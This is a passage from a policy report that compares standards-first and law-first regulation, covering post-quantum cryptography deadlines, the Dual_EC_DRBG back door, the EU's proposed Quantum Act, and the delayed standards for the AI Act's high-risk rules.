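| US agencies, most sensitive systems | Post-quantum key establishment | End of 2030 |
| US agencies, most sensitive systems | Post-quantum signatures | End of 2031 |
| US agencies, remaining systems | Full migration | 2035 |
| US national security systems | New purchases comply with CNSA 2.0 | From 1 January 2027 |
| US national security systems | Update or replace custom and older equipment | 2033 |
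| EU member states (roadmap) | Begin national plans and first steps | End of 2026 |
| EU member states (roadmap) | Migrate high-risk uses | End of 2030 |
| EU member states (roadmap) | Migrate medium-risk uses as far as feasible | End of 2035 |
| United Kingdom (guidance) | Find vulnerable systems; migrate priorities; finish | 2028; 2031; 2035 |
| Australia (guidance) | Complete the transition | 2030 |

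The 2035 date for remaining US systems comes from the OMB memorandum, as *NIST IR 8547* (2024) explains in a later update. Australia's date comes from *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a survey by the mobile operators' association GSMA. The EU dates come from a coordinated roadmap that member states agreed in June 2025 through their cybersecurity cooperation group. The roadmap doesn't bind private companies, although the Commission's proposed Quantum Act contains new encryption duties.

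Few of these instruments are binding law in the ordinary sense. The executive order instructs government departments, depends on available funding, and expressly gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A later president could revoke it. It reaches the private sector mainly through procurement, and the contractor rule would be the first part to affect companies directly. The case shows that a government can turn a good standard into an obligation for itself and its suppliers. The standards-first proposal needs a broader claim than this, because a general duty on private business would be a further step.

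One strength of the order is that it refers to NIST's approved standards instead of naming algorithms, so NIST can replace a broken method without a new order from the president.

That flexibility already looks useful. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to migrate faster, citing both the quantum threat and disclosures by frontier AI companies. A separate joint statement said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Few details are public, but Kelley's understanding in *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) is that AI found a weakness in existing algorithms. Kelley also notes that Anthropic separately published four papers on lattice problems, none of which shows that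 the new standards are broken. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the NSA also wants operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system.

### How far migration has got

The US government is behind even on preparation. GAO checked 24 major agencies against three practices, covering planning, funding and inventories of vulnerable cryptography, and found that none had fully carried them out. It blamed a shortage of expertise, among other causes, and made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. The 2022 target and more than four years of GAO warnings had not been enough to get agencies to finish this work. GAO published the results in October 2026, but they come from a restricted report of September 2025, so they don't show how agencies responded to the executive order.

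Ordinary web traffic has moved much faster. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of it, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the traffic from human users reaching its network used post-quantum key establishment. No law had required this. A few companies control the main browsers and the large server networks, and they could switch it on through software updates that most users never noticed. Post-quantum signatures lagged far behind because certificate issuers, browsers and hardware makers all have to change together.

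These two results suggest that a standard can spread without a mandate when a few companies can install it for everyone. Deadlines matter more for a hospital scanner or a tax agency's old database, whose owner must find the vulnerable code, pay to replace it and perhaps buy new hardware. EconoTimes reports that NIST estimates full adoption across existing technology could take 10 to 20 years. Counting from 2024, even a 10-year transition would last until 2034, just before the final US deadline. Coker reports that NIST warned in October that the federal dates "leave little margin".

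### Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard with a suspected back door

NIST had earlier published a standard that probably made its users less secure. Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST published in 2006 and ISO also adopted, was a method of generating the random numbers from which software makes secret keys. The NSA had promoted the method, and the standard supplied two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, without explaining where they came from.

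The generator multiplies the point Q by a secret number s to produce its output, and the point P by s to produce the next secret number. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose the points could know a number d for which P = dQ. They could then take one block of output, try about 65,000 possibilities to recover the point sQ, and multiply it by d. The result is sP, which gives the next secret number and therefore all later output.

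Shumow and Ferguson could not show that anyone knew d, and NIST left the method in place for six more years. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written a back door into the standard. NIST then advised against using the method and withdrew it in April 2014. RSA Security had already made it the default in a widely used commercial software toolkit. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company 10 million dollars to do so, though RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found that intruders had altered its code. Researchers later showed that the intruders had replaced Juniper's Q with one of their own, which made a weakness that perhaps only one agency could exploit available to someone else.

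Outside experts found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG within about a year, which counts in favour of openness. But they had no power to remove it, and companies that wanted federal certification had reason to follow the published standard. This is a serious problem for any plan to turn standards into law, because a legal duty to use Dual_EC_DRBG would have spread the damage further and made the method harder to abandon.

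The post-quantum competition had better safeguards. Outside teams designed the candidates and had to justify their design choices, and rivals had a strong incentive to look for faults. Some distrust still remains. Bernstein sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with the NSA over the competition, and South Korea and China have started their own selection processes.

### Would the same order work for frontier AI?

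From the start, cryptographers could describe the attacker, the quantum computer and the algorithm it would run, and they agreed on what counted as a break. People worry about many harms from frontier AI, including fraud, help with building weapons, unfair decisions and loss of human control, and they disagree about how likely and how serious each is. A standards committee cannot settle those disagreements by choosing a better test. Some narrower AI problems resemble cryptography, such as preventing the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and standards could reasonably come first for those.

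Outsiders could also test the security claims. When Beullens published the attack on Rainbow, anyone could run the code and recover a key. An AI tester can likewise prove that a safeguard failed by getting a model to produce something forbidden. A test that finds no failure is harder to interpret, since a model's behaviour changes with the wording of a request and the tools it can use. Cryptography has a similar problem, as SIKE showed when it was broken after years of public scrutiny. But cryptographers could attack a published design for years while it changed little, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months and usually keep the weights private.

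Most of the field was willing to accept NIST as convener, despite its history. According to GSMA, Australia, Belgium and Canada all base their plans on NIST's algorithms. Companies wanted a single standard because their devices have to work together, as with Wi-Fi. For AI, by contrast, ISO and IEC, the European standards bodies and NIST are all working on overlapping texts, and developers face no similar pressure to agree on safety tests.

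NIST could spend more than seven years on its competition because no attacker had a quantum computer capable of breaking existing encryption, even if some were already recording traffic to decrypt later. More than a billion people now use AI, so a standards process that long would leave them without enforceable protection through several generations of models.

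## The European Commission's proposed Quantum Act

The EU has no law specifically for quantum technologies, and its 2025 roadmap for replacing vulnerable encryption is only a coordinated plan. On 25 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Quantum Act, a draft regulation numbered COM(2026) 965. It has little in common with the AI Act. Most of it concerns funding, coordinating and protecting European quantum companies, and it largely leaves technical standards to the bodies already writing them. The main exception is encryption, where the Act would attach technical conditions to some public purchases.

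### Why the Commission proposed it

The Commission believes that Europe's main problem is a shortage of private capital. *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about a third of the world's quantum companies are in Europe and that European governments have announced €8.6 billion of public funding, compared with €5.3 billion in the United States. But EU start-ups raised only €1.1 billion from private investors in 2025, while US start-ups raised about €7 billion.

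The preparatory work pointed towards industrial policy from the start. The European Commission's *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* presented the Act as the main legislative follow-up to the EU's quantum strategy of July 2025. European Parliament Research's *Quantum act* (2026), a briefing published five days before the proposal, set out the options for research programmes, investment and supply chains. In all three areas, the Commission chose something close to the most interventionist option. Tar's *EU Quantum Act could arrive this year to support industry scale-up* (2026) reports that Thomas Skordas, a senior Commission official, had said in September that the aim was to help companies grow through procurement, investment and better coordination of national programmes.

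The same briefing lists the treaty articles the Commission was using as the basis for its work, all of which concern industrial or research policy. The industrial policy article lets the EU support companies but rules out harmonising national laws. The AI Act rests mainly on a different article, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for the single market. The Commission may have added other articles to the final text, but the original ones would not easily have supported compulsory safety rules for quantum products.

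### The three pillars

According to the European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, the Act has three pillars: research excellence, bringing quantum technology into use, and keeping systems and supplies secure. A Quantum Europe Framework Initiative would deliver all three by bringing EU and national programmes together. Member states would have to align their national strategies with the initiative's priorities, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Quantum Act* (2026). The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which manages Europe's public supercomputers, would run the initiative.

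Under the research pillar, the initiative would connect leading institutes and hold "Grand Challenges", funding competitions each aimed at a particular technical obstacle. The Brussels Times' *EU Quantum Act to target encryption, supply chains, and new investment push* (2026) gives the examples of making quantum computers work reliably despite errors and building navigation devices that need no satellite signal.

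The second pillar is for companies trying to turn research into products. A shared European platform would give them access to quantum computers and simulation software, according to Netzwoche's *EU-Kommission legt Gesetz zur Förderung der Quantenindustrie vor* (2026). A small number of innovation hubs would offer engineering help, equipment and training. Every member state would also set up at least one centre to help companies find uses for the technology and apply for funding. The EU could name a market-ready project a "strategic project", which would make it easier to get EU money to expand production.

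A Quantum Strategy Board of Commission and member state representatives would coordinate the programmes, and a European Quantum Alliance would bring in companies and universities.

The proposed measures have no fixed budget. The Commission acknowledged that funding depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and on the rules of the programmes it funds, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry* (2026). The Act would also provide the legal basis for a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to buy shares in companies working on quantum technologies, semiconductors, cloud computing and AI. Le Monde Informatique notes that the *Financial Times* and Reuters have reported a figure of up to €50 billion for the fund, but the Commission has not set an amount.

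### Who could sell to public buyers

The most restrictive part of the proposal is a procurement rule that favours EU-controlled suppliers. According to Stanciuc, a company would qualify only if no non-EU state, business or individual controls it. European subsidiaries of American or Chinese groups would not qualify. IBM, for example, would count as foreign-controlled even though it runs a quantum data centre in Germany. The rule also covers subcontractors, and the Commission could require certain critical parts to come only from EU-controlled suppliers.

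Accounts of the rule differ on how much it covers. Stanciuc describes a general ban on public bodies buying quantum technology from anyone else, except partners the EU has approved through agreements with their home countries. Reuters, as cited by Le Monde Informatique, describes a rule that reserves only certain contracts and leaves room for foreign suppliers whose countries have reciprocal agreements with the EU. The press service Science Media Center Germany, introducing the expert comments in *Tech-Souveränität* (Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues, 2026), describes a restriction on selected strategic infrastructure and industrial projects, in which companies outside EU control could take part under strict conditions. Two of the three accounts thus describe a narrower rule, under which a public university could probably buy a routine American sensor for a physics laboratory. It might be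 unable to do so under the general ban.

The Commission and member states would also monitor supply chains together to identify critical suppliers and components and look for ways to reduce dependence on them. This could help the Commission identify which parts to restrict, though monitoring alone would not stop a company from buying abroad.

Researchers and companies gave their first public reactions on 30 November at the European Quantum Technologies Conference in Dublin. *Quantum leaders back EU's Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as supportive but worried about supplies. Cécile Perrault of the industry group QuIC called the proposal "great" but objected to restrictions on critical components. Lene Oddershede of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which funds quantum research, pointed out that Europe does not produce several materials the field needs,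 and said its borders were becoming "a bit too tight" for the partners and chips it still depends on. These objections are serious because the law is meant to help companies grow, and a start-up that cannot use the best available refrigerator or laser may build a worse machine.

The procurement rule also does not require products to meet a technical standard. It restricts only who owns the supplier, so an EU-controlled company could satisfy it with a device that performs badly.

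### Encryption duties

The proposed act would require products bought under certain public IT contracts to be compatible with post-quantum cryptography and to let operators swap algorithms (crypto-agility), according to ICTjournal's *L'UE veut accélérer l'industrialisation des technologies quantiques* (2026). Netzwoche reports that this requirement concerns authorities subject to NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive.

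The Commission could also set binding deadlines for migration. Science Media Center describes requirements and time limits for member states as well, but neither it nor ICTjournal gives dates. The Commission could make the 2030 and 2035 dates in the member states' roadmap compulsory or choose earlier ones. Leaving the choice to the Commission would let it respond to new estimates of when a quantum computer could break existing encryption, without waiting for a new law from Parliament and the Council.

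This part of the Act comes closest to putting standards before binding law. NIST published its first post-quantum standards more than two years before the Commission proposed the Act, so legislators can require protection that engineers already know how to build.

### What the proposal leaves out

Before the Commission published its proposal, the law firm Gleiss Lutz noted that CEN, CENELEC, ETSI and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA were already working on quantum standards, and asked whether the Act would give that work a mandatory framework. The Commission had invited standards bodies, among others, to comment in 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission invites contributions to shape future EU Quantum Act* (2025). Science Media Center found that the draft largely lacks rules on standards, safety or banned practices.

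| Subject | In the proposal |
|---|---|
| Technical standards for quantum products | Largely absent |
| Safety rules and banned practices | Largely absent |
| Testing | Shared facilities for researchers and companies |
| Certification of products or companies | Absent from the Commission's announcement |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Absent from the Commission's announcement |
| Impact assessments by developers | Absent from the Commission's announcement |
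| Encryption | Technical conditions for some public IT purchases |

The last three absences are less certain than the first two, because a short announcement could easily omit a minor provision such as a sandbox clause. It would be less likely to omit a compulsory certificate for quantum companies, which would affect the whole industry. The impact assessment named in the Commission's call for evidence is a study by officials of the likely effects of their own proposal, and it places no duty on developers.

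The New Legislative Framework cannot apply to quantum products without essential requirements for them to meet. The Commission could still ask CEN and CENELEC for quantum standards, because EU rules allow such requests in support of policies as well as laws. But a company that followed the resulting standard would gain no presumption of conformity, because its product would have no legal requirement to meet. The company would need some other reason to follow the standard, such as a customer's demand.

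Other EU laws cover part of the gap. The EU already controls exports of some quantum equipment under its rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. General security rules for digital products can also apply to quantum devices. Neither set of rules was designed to regulate, for example, police use of quantum sensors to detect people through walls.

Science Media Center attributes the omissions to the state of the technology. The EU wrote the AI Act to contain the risks of systems already in use, whereas the applications of quantum computing and communication are still mostly hypothetical and most quantum sensors are immature. The standards-first article in *Science* starts from the same premise, and both are open to the objection that some quantum products are already on sale.

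Matthias Kettemann, who heads the Quantum Ethics Lab at the University of Innsbruck, welcomes the Act as a sign that the Commission understands the strategic importance of quantum technologies, and approves of its attention to encryption. But he finds its view of the field too limited to industry and security. Because many applications are still in development, he thinks the Commission should have used this stage to set out ethical principles and build fundamental rights into the technology, which the EU only partly managed to do with social media and AI.

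Kettemann's argument is stronger for principles than for detailed prohibitions. Legislators can say that the makers of a future sensor should consider privacy without knowing how the sensor will work, but they would need to know much more to ban a particular use without also blocking harmless ones. But a principle with no duty attached may change little, and Kettemann's comments do not specify who would check that developers follow it.

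DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the EU to hold off on regulation until the technologies had matured and gaps in the law were clear. It also asked for more funding and for public buyers to create an early market. The think tank ECIPE had warned that a regulation-first Quantum Act could be premature, citing the revisions that the AI Act needed. The proposal largely follows this advice on safety rules, but its preference for EU-controlled suppliers is harder to reconcile with DIGITALEUROPE's request for closer work with trusted partners abroad.

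### The OECD Recommendation

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a Recommendation on Quantum Technologies in May 2026. It is a political commitment, so governments that adhere to it are expected to do their best to carry it out but face no legal penalty if they don't. The Quantum Act, by contrast, would be a regulation, which applies directly in every EU member state.

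Non-binding texts can influence later law. The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act closely follows the one in the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, as revised in 2023. A quantum recommendation could likewise give governments common terms before they legislate. Kettemann counts it among the existing international reference points, along with a G7 vision and principles from the World Economic Forum, and regrets that the Commission did not add a European vision of responsible development.

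The OECD is a less promising place than ISO and IEC for rivals to reach agreement. China is not an OECD member, although non-members can adhere to OECD recommendations. Chinese experts do, however, lead several projects in the international quantum standards committee.

### Standards-first or industrial policy?

The proposal is mainly industrial policy. Like the *Science* paper, it avoids banning uses that nobody can yet foresee. But the paper recommends that experts use the waiting period to build standards and a certifiable quality management system, while the Commission would use it to build an industry. The proposal also contains little of the regulatory half of Kop's *Towards a European Quantum Act*, the academic blueprint that preceded it.

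The shared testing facilities could still help the standards-first plan. A public facility that tests many machines in the same way would give experts evidence to help them agree on performance measures, which they have not yet done. Its usefulness would depend on whether its operators published their methods and results, and on whether foreign companies could test their machines there.

The preference for EU-controlled suppliers works against the plan's aim of using standards to bring rivals together. American and Chinese experts could still sit on the same committees as Europeans, but their companies would have less reason to adopt a standard that European buyers favour if they could not win those buyers' contracts.

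### Where the proposal stands

As of early December 2026, the Act is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council must both approve it, and either can seek changes, such as adding rules on standards or safety. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Turning science into entrepreneurship to create Europe’s ‘Quantum Valley’*, expected Parliament's industry and research committee to take the lead while member states prepare their position in the Council. The two institutions would then negotiate a final text.

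The EU's Chips Act, a similar mix of subsidies and supply-chain policy, took about nineteen months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Quantum Act would take effect in mid-2028. If the Commission then made the roadmap's 2030 target for high-risk uses binding, public authorities would have at most two and a half years' notice.

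## The EU AI Act's high-risk rules: a law that came before its standards

Supporters of a standards-first approach often cite the AI Act as a warning. Unlike the proposed Quantum Act, it sets compulsory safety requirements, and it relies on harmonised standards for how companies can meet them. The EU passed the law in 2024 and planned to apply many of its high-risk rules from August 2026, but the standards were not ready. In July 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. By October, companies had one finished standard they could rely on.

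The rules apply mainly to the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider must assess and reduce the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act therefore requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to limit errors, but it does not specify how many wrong rejections are too many or how to count them.

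### Three years to the first standard

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the Act. The table combines the committee secretariat's timeline in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) with dates from Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, and from the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman.

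| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the AI Act |
| February 2025 | Commission reviews all the drafts and finds faults |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | Commission issues a new request, with a deadline of August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency drafting measures |
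| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| August 2026 | Second deadline passes with the other standards unfinished |
| October 2026 | Commission cites EN 18286 in the Official Journal |

EN 18286 took three years and two months from request to adoption, almost exactly the average drafting time for a harmonised standard written in Europe. The Commission then cited it within about three months, whereas submission and citation usually take more than a year. The drafting schedule was unusual because the first deadline gave the committee 23 months to write a whole set of standards in a field where it had few earlier texts to copy.

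The emergency measures sped up the work by limiting some participation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The committee could also skip the final formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry, an earlier stage open to national members and other interested parties, had a positive outcome. It would then hold comments from the enquiry until the next edition. EN 18286 does not seem to have skipped the formal vote, since its catalogue entry shows one that closed in June 2026.

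CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards to be available by the end of 2026. In October, all except EN 18286 were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The unfinished texts cover risk management, cybersecurity, conformity assessment (the checks a system must pass before it goes on sale) and a "trustworthiness framework" that includes logging, transparency and human oversight. Further standards on datasets, bias and computer vision will supplement them. The risk management standard had reached a public enquiry, with a draft dated May 2026. These drafts contain most of what a provider needs to know about the product itself.

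### Why the drafting took so long

The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within an organisation, could not support Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Adopting an existing standard would have saved time, but the Commission found "foundational differences" between the two texts' concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 assesses effects on people as part of managing its own objectives, so it might record a biased hiring tool as a threat to its reputation, whereas under the Act the relevant risk is the harm to applicants. JTC 21's draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), accordingly excludes risks to organisations from its scope.

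Fundamental rights made the work even harder. Engineers have long estimated how likely a machine is to injure someone and how badly. The draft applies the same two measures, probability and severity, to rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. But whether an interference with a right is acceptable can depend on its purpose and on whether the person can challenge it, and neither of these is a probability. A separate annex to the draft covers how protection of rights varies and how a provider might set criteria for interfering with them.

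The committee also had to decide how specific to make the standards. About a dozen officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025 and identified the level of detail in the technical requirements as one of the main problems. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards includes wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. These criteria are hard to meet when one set of standards has to cover hiring software, exam grading and medical scanners. No single error limit would suit them all, and people disagree about what would be fair even within one field.

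The May 2026 draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Experts can agree on such a text more easily than on a number. However, although a regulator can easily check whether a provider has met its own criteria, the standard offers little help in judging whether those criteria were strict enough.

Staffing also caused delays. In September 2025, the secretariat told EU governments that many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards, and asked national bodies to support them. It also pointed out that including many views takes time. The emergency measures addressed both problems by giving the slowest drafts to fewer, more experienced people, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's efforts to be inclusive.

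### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 is a quality management system standard, the type of instrument that Aboy and co-authors want for quantum technologies. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the structure of the standard's October 2025 draft, which treats quality as compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers.

The maker of the hiring software would first identify those requirements and write a strategy for meeting them. It would define managers' responsibilities and make sure it had enough competent staff. During development it would document each stage of design, how it handled data and risks, and how it tested the software. Once customers were using the product, the company would monitor it, control changes and suppliers, report serious incidents and correct faults. Managers would review the whole system and improve it.

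An annex describes how to consult people about effects on their fundamental rights, but it is "informative", which means it is only guidance. A company that already has a quality system, such as a medical device maker that follows ISO 13485, can add the new procedures to it rather than run a second one.

Since 14 October 2026, providers that follow EN 18286 have had a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. The presumption does not extend to the hiring software's accuracy or the quality of its training data. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in announcing that "This standard changes everything", because the product standards are still missing. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write EN 18286, expects it to bring stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard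 Approved under the AI Act* (2026). ANEC may be right, but the standard is too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

The AI Act also requires less outside checking than the quantum proposal, under which an independent auditor would certify the company. The Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring and credit software, carry out their own conformity assessment, though a regulator may inspect them later.

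### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission originally wanted to delay the duties until the standards were ready. According to the leasing industry association Leaseurope, a transition period for stand-alone systems would have begun once harmonised standards and common specifications were available, with a final date in case they never became available. AI Tech Connect's *EU AI Act delay* gives the transition as six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, or twelve months for AI embedded in regulated products.

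Parliament and the Council dropped this trigger. They kept the Commission's final dates and made them the only ones.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards are ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Embedded in products such as medical devices, machinery and toys | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards are ready, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

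The Commission's version would have added a standards-first rule to an existing law. It would have given companies some time with the standards before the duties began, unless the final date came first. But companies would not have known when that period would start, and those with experts on the committee might have gained from slow drafting. Fixed dates avoid both problems, but the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished, and they cannot start sooner if the standards are finished early.

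The second recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that late standards, together with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Finishing the standards earlier would therefore have solved only part of the problem, because the national authorities would still have been late.

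The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the stand-alone duties would have applied, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies that had prepared for August had spent money to meet a deadline that was then postponed, while those that had bet on a delay were right.

The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category. An AI component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Features that merely assist users or improve performance don't count. The Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements for products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

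Other parts of the Act kept their timetable, including the duties on general-purpose models and most transparency rules. Legislators also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on marketing AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. No harmonised standard defines those safeguards, but the recitals refer to the state of the art and give examples, such as training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output.

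The ban took effect less than five months after the regulation was signed, so the EU can act quickly without a standard when the harm is easy to identify and almost everyone condemns it. That is harder with credit scoring, where lenders have a legitimate purpose and people disagree about how much error or bias to tolerate.

### Objections to the delay and to the rules themselves

The delay leaves people without the Act's high-risk protections in areas such as hiring, credit and policing for another 16 months. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but an applicant who suspects a biased ranking cannot assume the provider has tested for bias as the Act would require. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

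The delay could weaken protection for longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus keeps this grace period and, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes, clarifies its scope. Providers therefore have longer to sell systems that may never have to comply, which is hard to reconcile with the assurance in the recital that the changes do not reduce the level of protection.

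Other critics think the rules themselves are the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has only bought time. If Raposo is right, better standards will not help much, because companies will understand their duties and still find them excessive. But if companies mainly lack technical detail, the standards should make compliance noticeably cheaper. Nobody can test which explanation is right until the remaining standards are finished and companies have tried to use them.

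The Commission has little time left to cite the standards. To give providers of stand-alone systems the six months it first proposed, it would have to do so by the start of June 2027. If citation again took three months, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the standards by about March. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance could help a company understand its duties, but it would not create a presumption of conformity.

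### Did the EU really take the reverse approach?

Legislators and standards experts worked in parallel on the EU AI Act, and the legislators finished first. JTC 21 began work three years before the Act was published, and the European Commission requested standards 14 months before publication. The Commission's second request records that the first one concerned the proposal for the Act. These dates only partly support Gasser's statement to TUM that Europe took "the reverse approach" with AI, passing the law and leaving experts to work out what it meant.

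Because work on the Act and its standards ran in parallel, the Commission had to replace its original standards request with one that matched the final Act. It did so in June 2025, after the first deadline had passed.

Gasser's warning that a law without standards would create legal uncertainty has better support, since the Omnibus acknowledges that the delay in standards made compliance harder. However, a later starting date in the original Act would have avoided much of this, even if the law still came before the standards.

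The EU could instead have started from standards that experts had already agreed on, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which was published before the EU adopted the Act. However, that standard dealt with a different kind of risk. The Commission had to request standards on harm to people's safety and rights, and without the law there might have been no such standards. One example cannot prove this, since ISO might have written a suitable standard later, but companies have less commercial reason to pay for a standard that mainly protects other people.

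If legislators had adapted the Act to ISO/IEC 42001, an international committee would have decided whose risks the law should address, a political choice that most people would expect a parliament to make. A supporter of standards-first could still argue that legislators should have done so, because it would have been faster and would have suited companies that operate worldwide.

### Who writes the standards

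Even with the law in place, JTC 21 makes choices that affect people's rights, such as leaving providers to set their own thresholds. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who come from more than 20 countries. Seven Commission officials observe without a vote and comment on legal questions. The Commission plans to use its own staff instead of outside consultants for the final review.

Four organisations with a recognised role under EU law represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. At least one has real influence, since Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The environmental group mostly follows the work. EU grants support all four, from an average of €366,000 a year for the trade unions to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, but this money must cover standards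 in every field.

Industry's share of the standards work is in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission has no official figures but cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. However, some independents may be consultants with industry clients, and a head count doesn't show who writes the text. Outsiders can't check industry's share themselves because the membership list doesn't name the experts' employers.

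CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents outside the participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts experts from revealing who else attended meetings. ETUC publishes a newsletter to widen participation, but even there it has to tell readers that work in progress is confidential and refer them to their national standards body.

Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including disclosure of affiliations and minutes. The Commission replies that those groups' conflict-of-interest rules would shut out AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but it doesn't explain why the public should not know whom the experts work for. On disclosure, the Commission says only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

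CEN and CENELEC's national members normally sell finished standards, including EN 18286. But the Commission accepts that the Court of Justice's March 2024 ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* obliges it to disclose harmonised standards in the public interest once the Official Journal has cited them. The Official Journal cited EN 18286 in October 2026, so the public should now be able to get it free from the Commission. The public can comment on the other standards during public enquiries but has no similar right to obtain the drafts.

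It is less clear whether the ruling affects the drafting process. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission properly reviews the substance of the standards (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)). She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, a request her office publicised two days later, but her suggestions are not binding.

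Gasser accepts the criticism that standard-setting is not democratic in the way a parliament is, and that powerful companies dominate some committees. But he answers the charge that it is technocratic by arguing that standards bodies also bring in researchers, public authorities and civil society, and that elected legislators still make the binding rules afterwards. He cites the efforts to include civil society in Europe's AI standards as evidence that the shortcomings can be addressed.

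That example depends heavily on the law. An EU regulation obliges the European standards bodies to involve small businesses and civil society, and under the Commission's request, CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have done so. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard that does not protect the rights in the Act. An international committee that started work before any legislation would have none of these obligations unless governments or its own members imposed them.

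## Rules for frontier AI developers in the EU, California and New York

The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. It kept its timetable for the most advanced general-purpose models, although they have no harmonised standards either. California and New York have also legislated without waiting for standards. In all three places, the main instrument is a document in which each large developer sets out how it will assess and reduce the most serious risks from its models. Developers therefore use their own methods to meet the legal duty, though shared standards may follow.

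### EU duties for models with systemic risk

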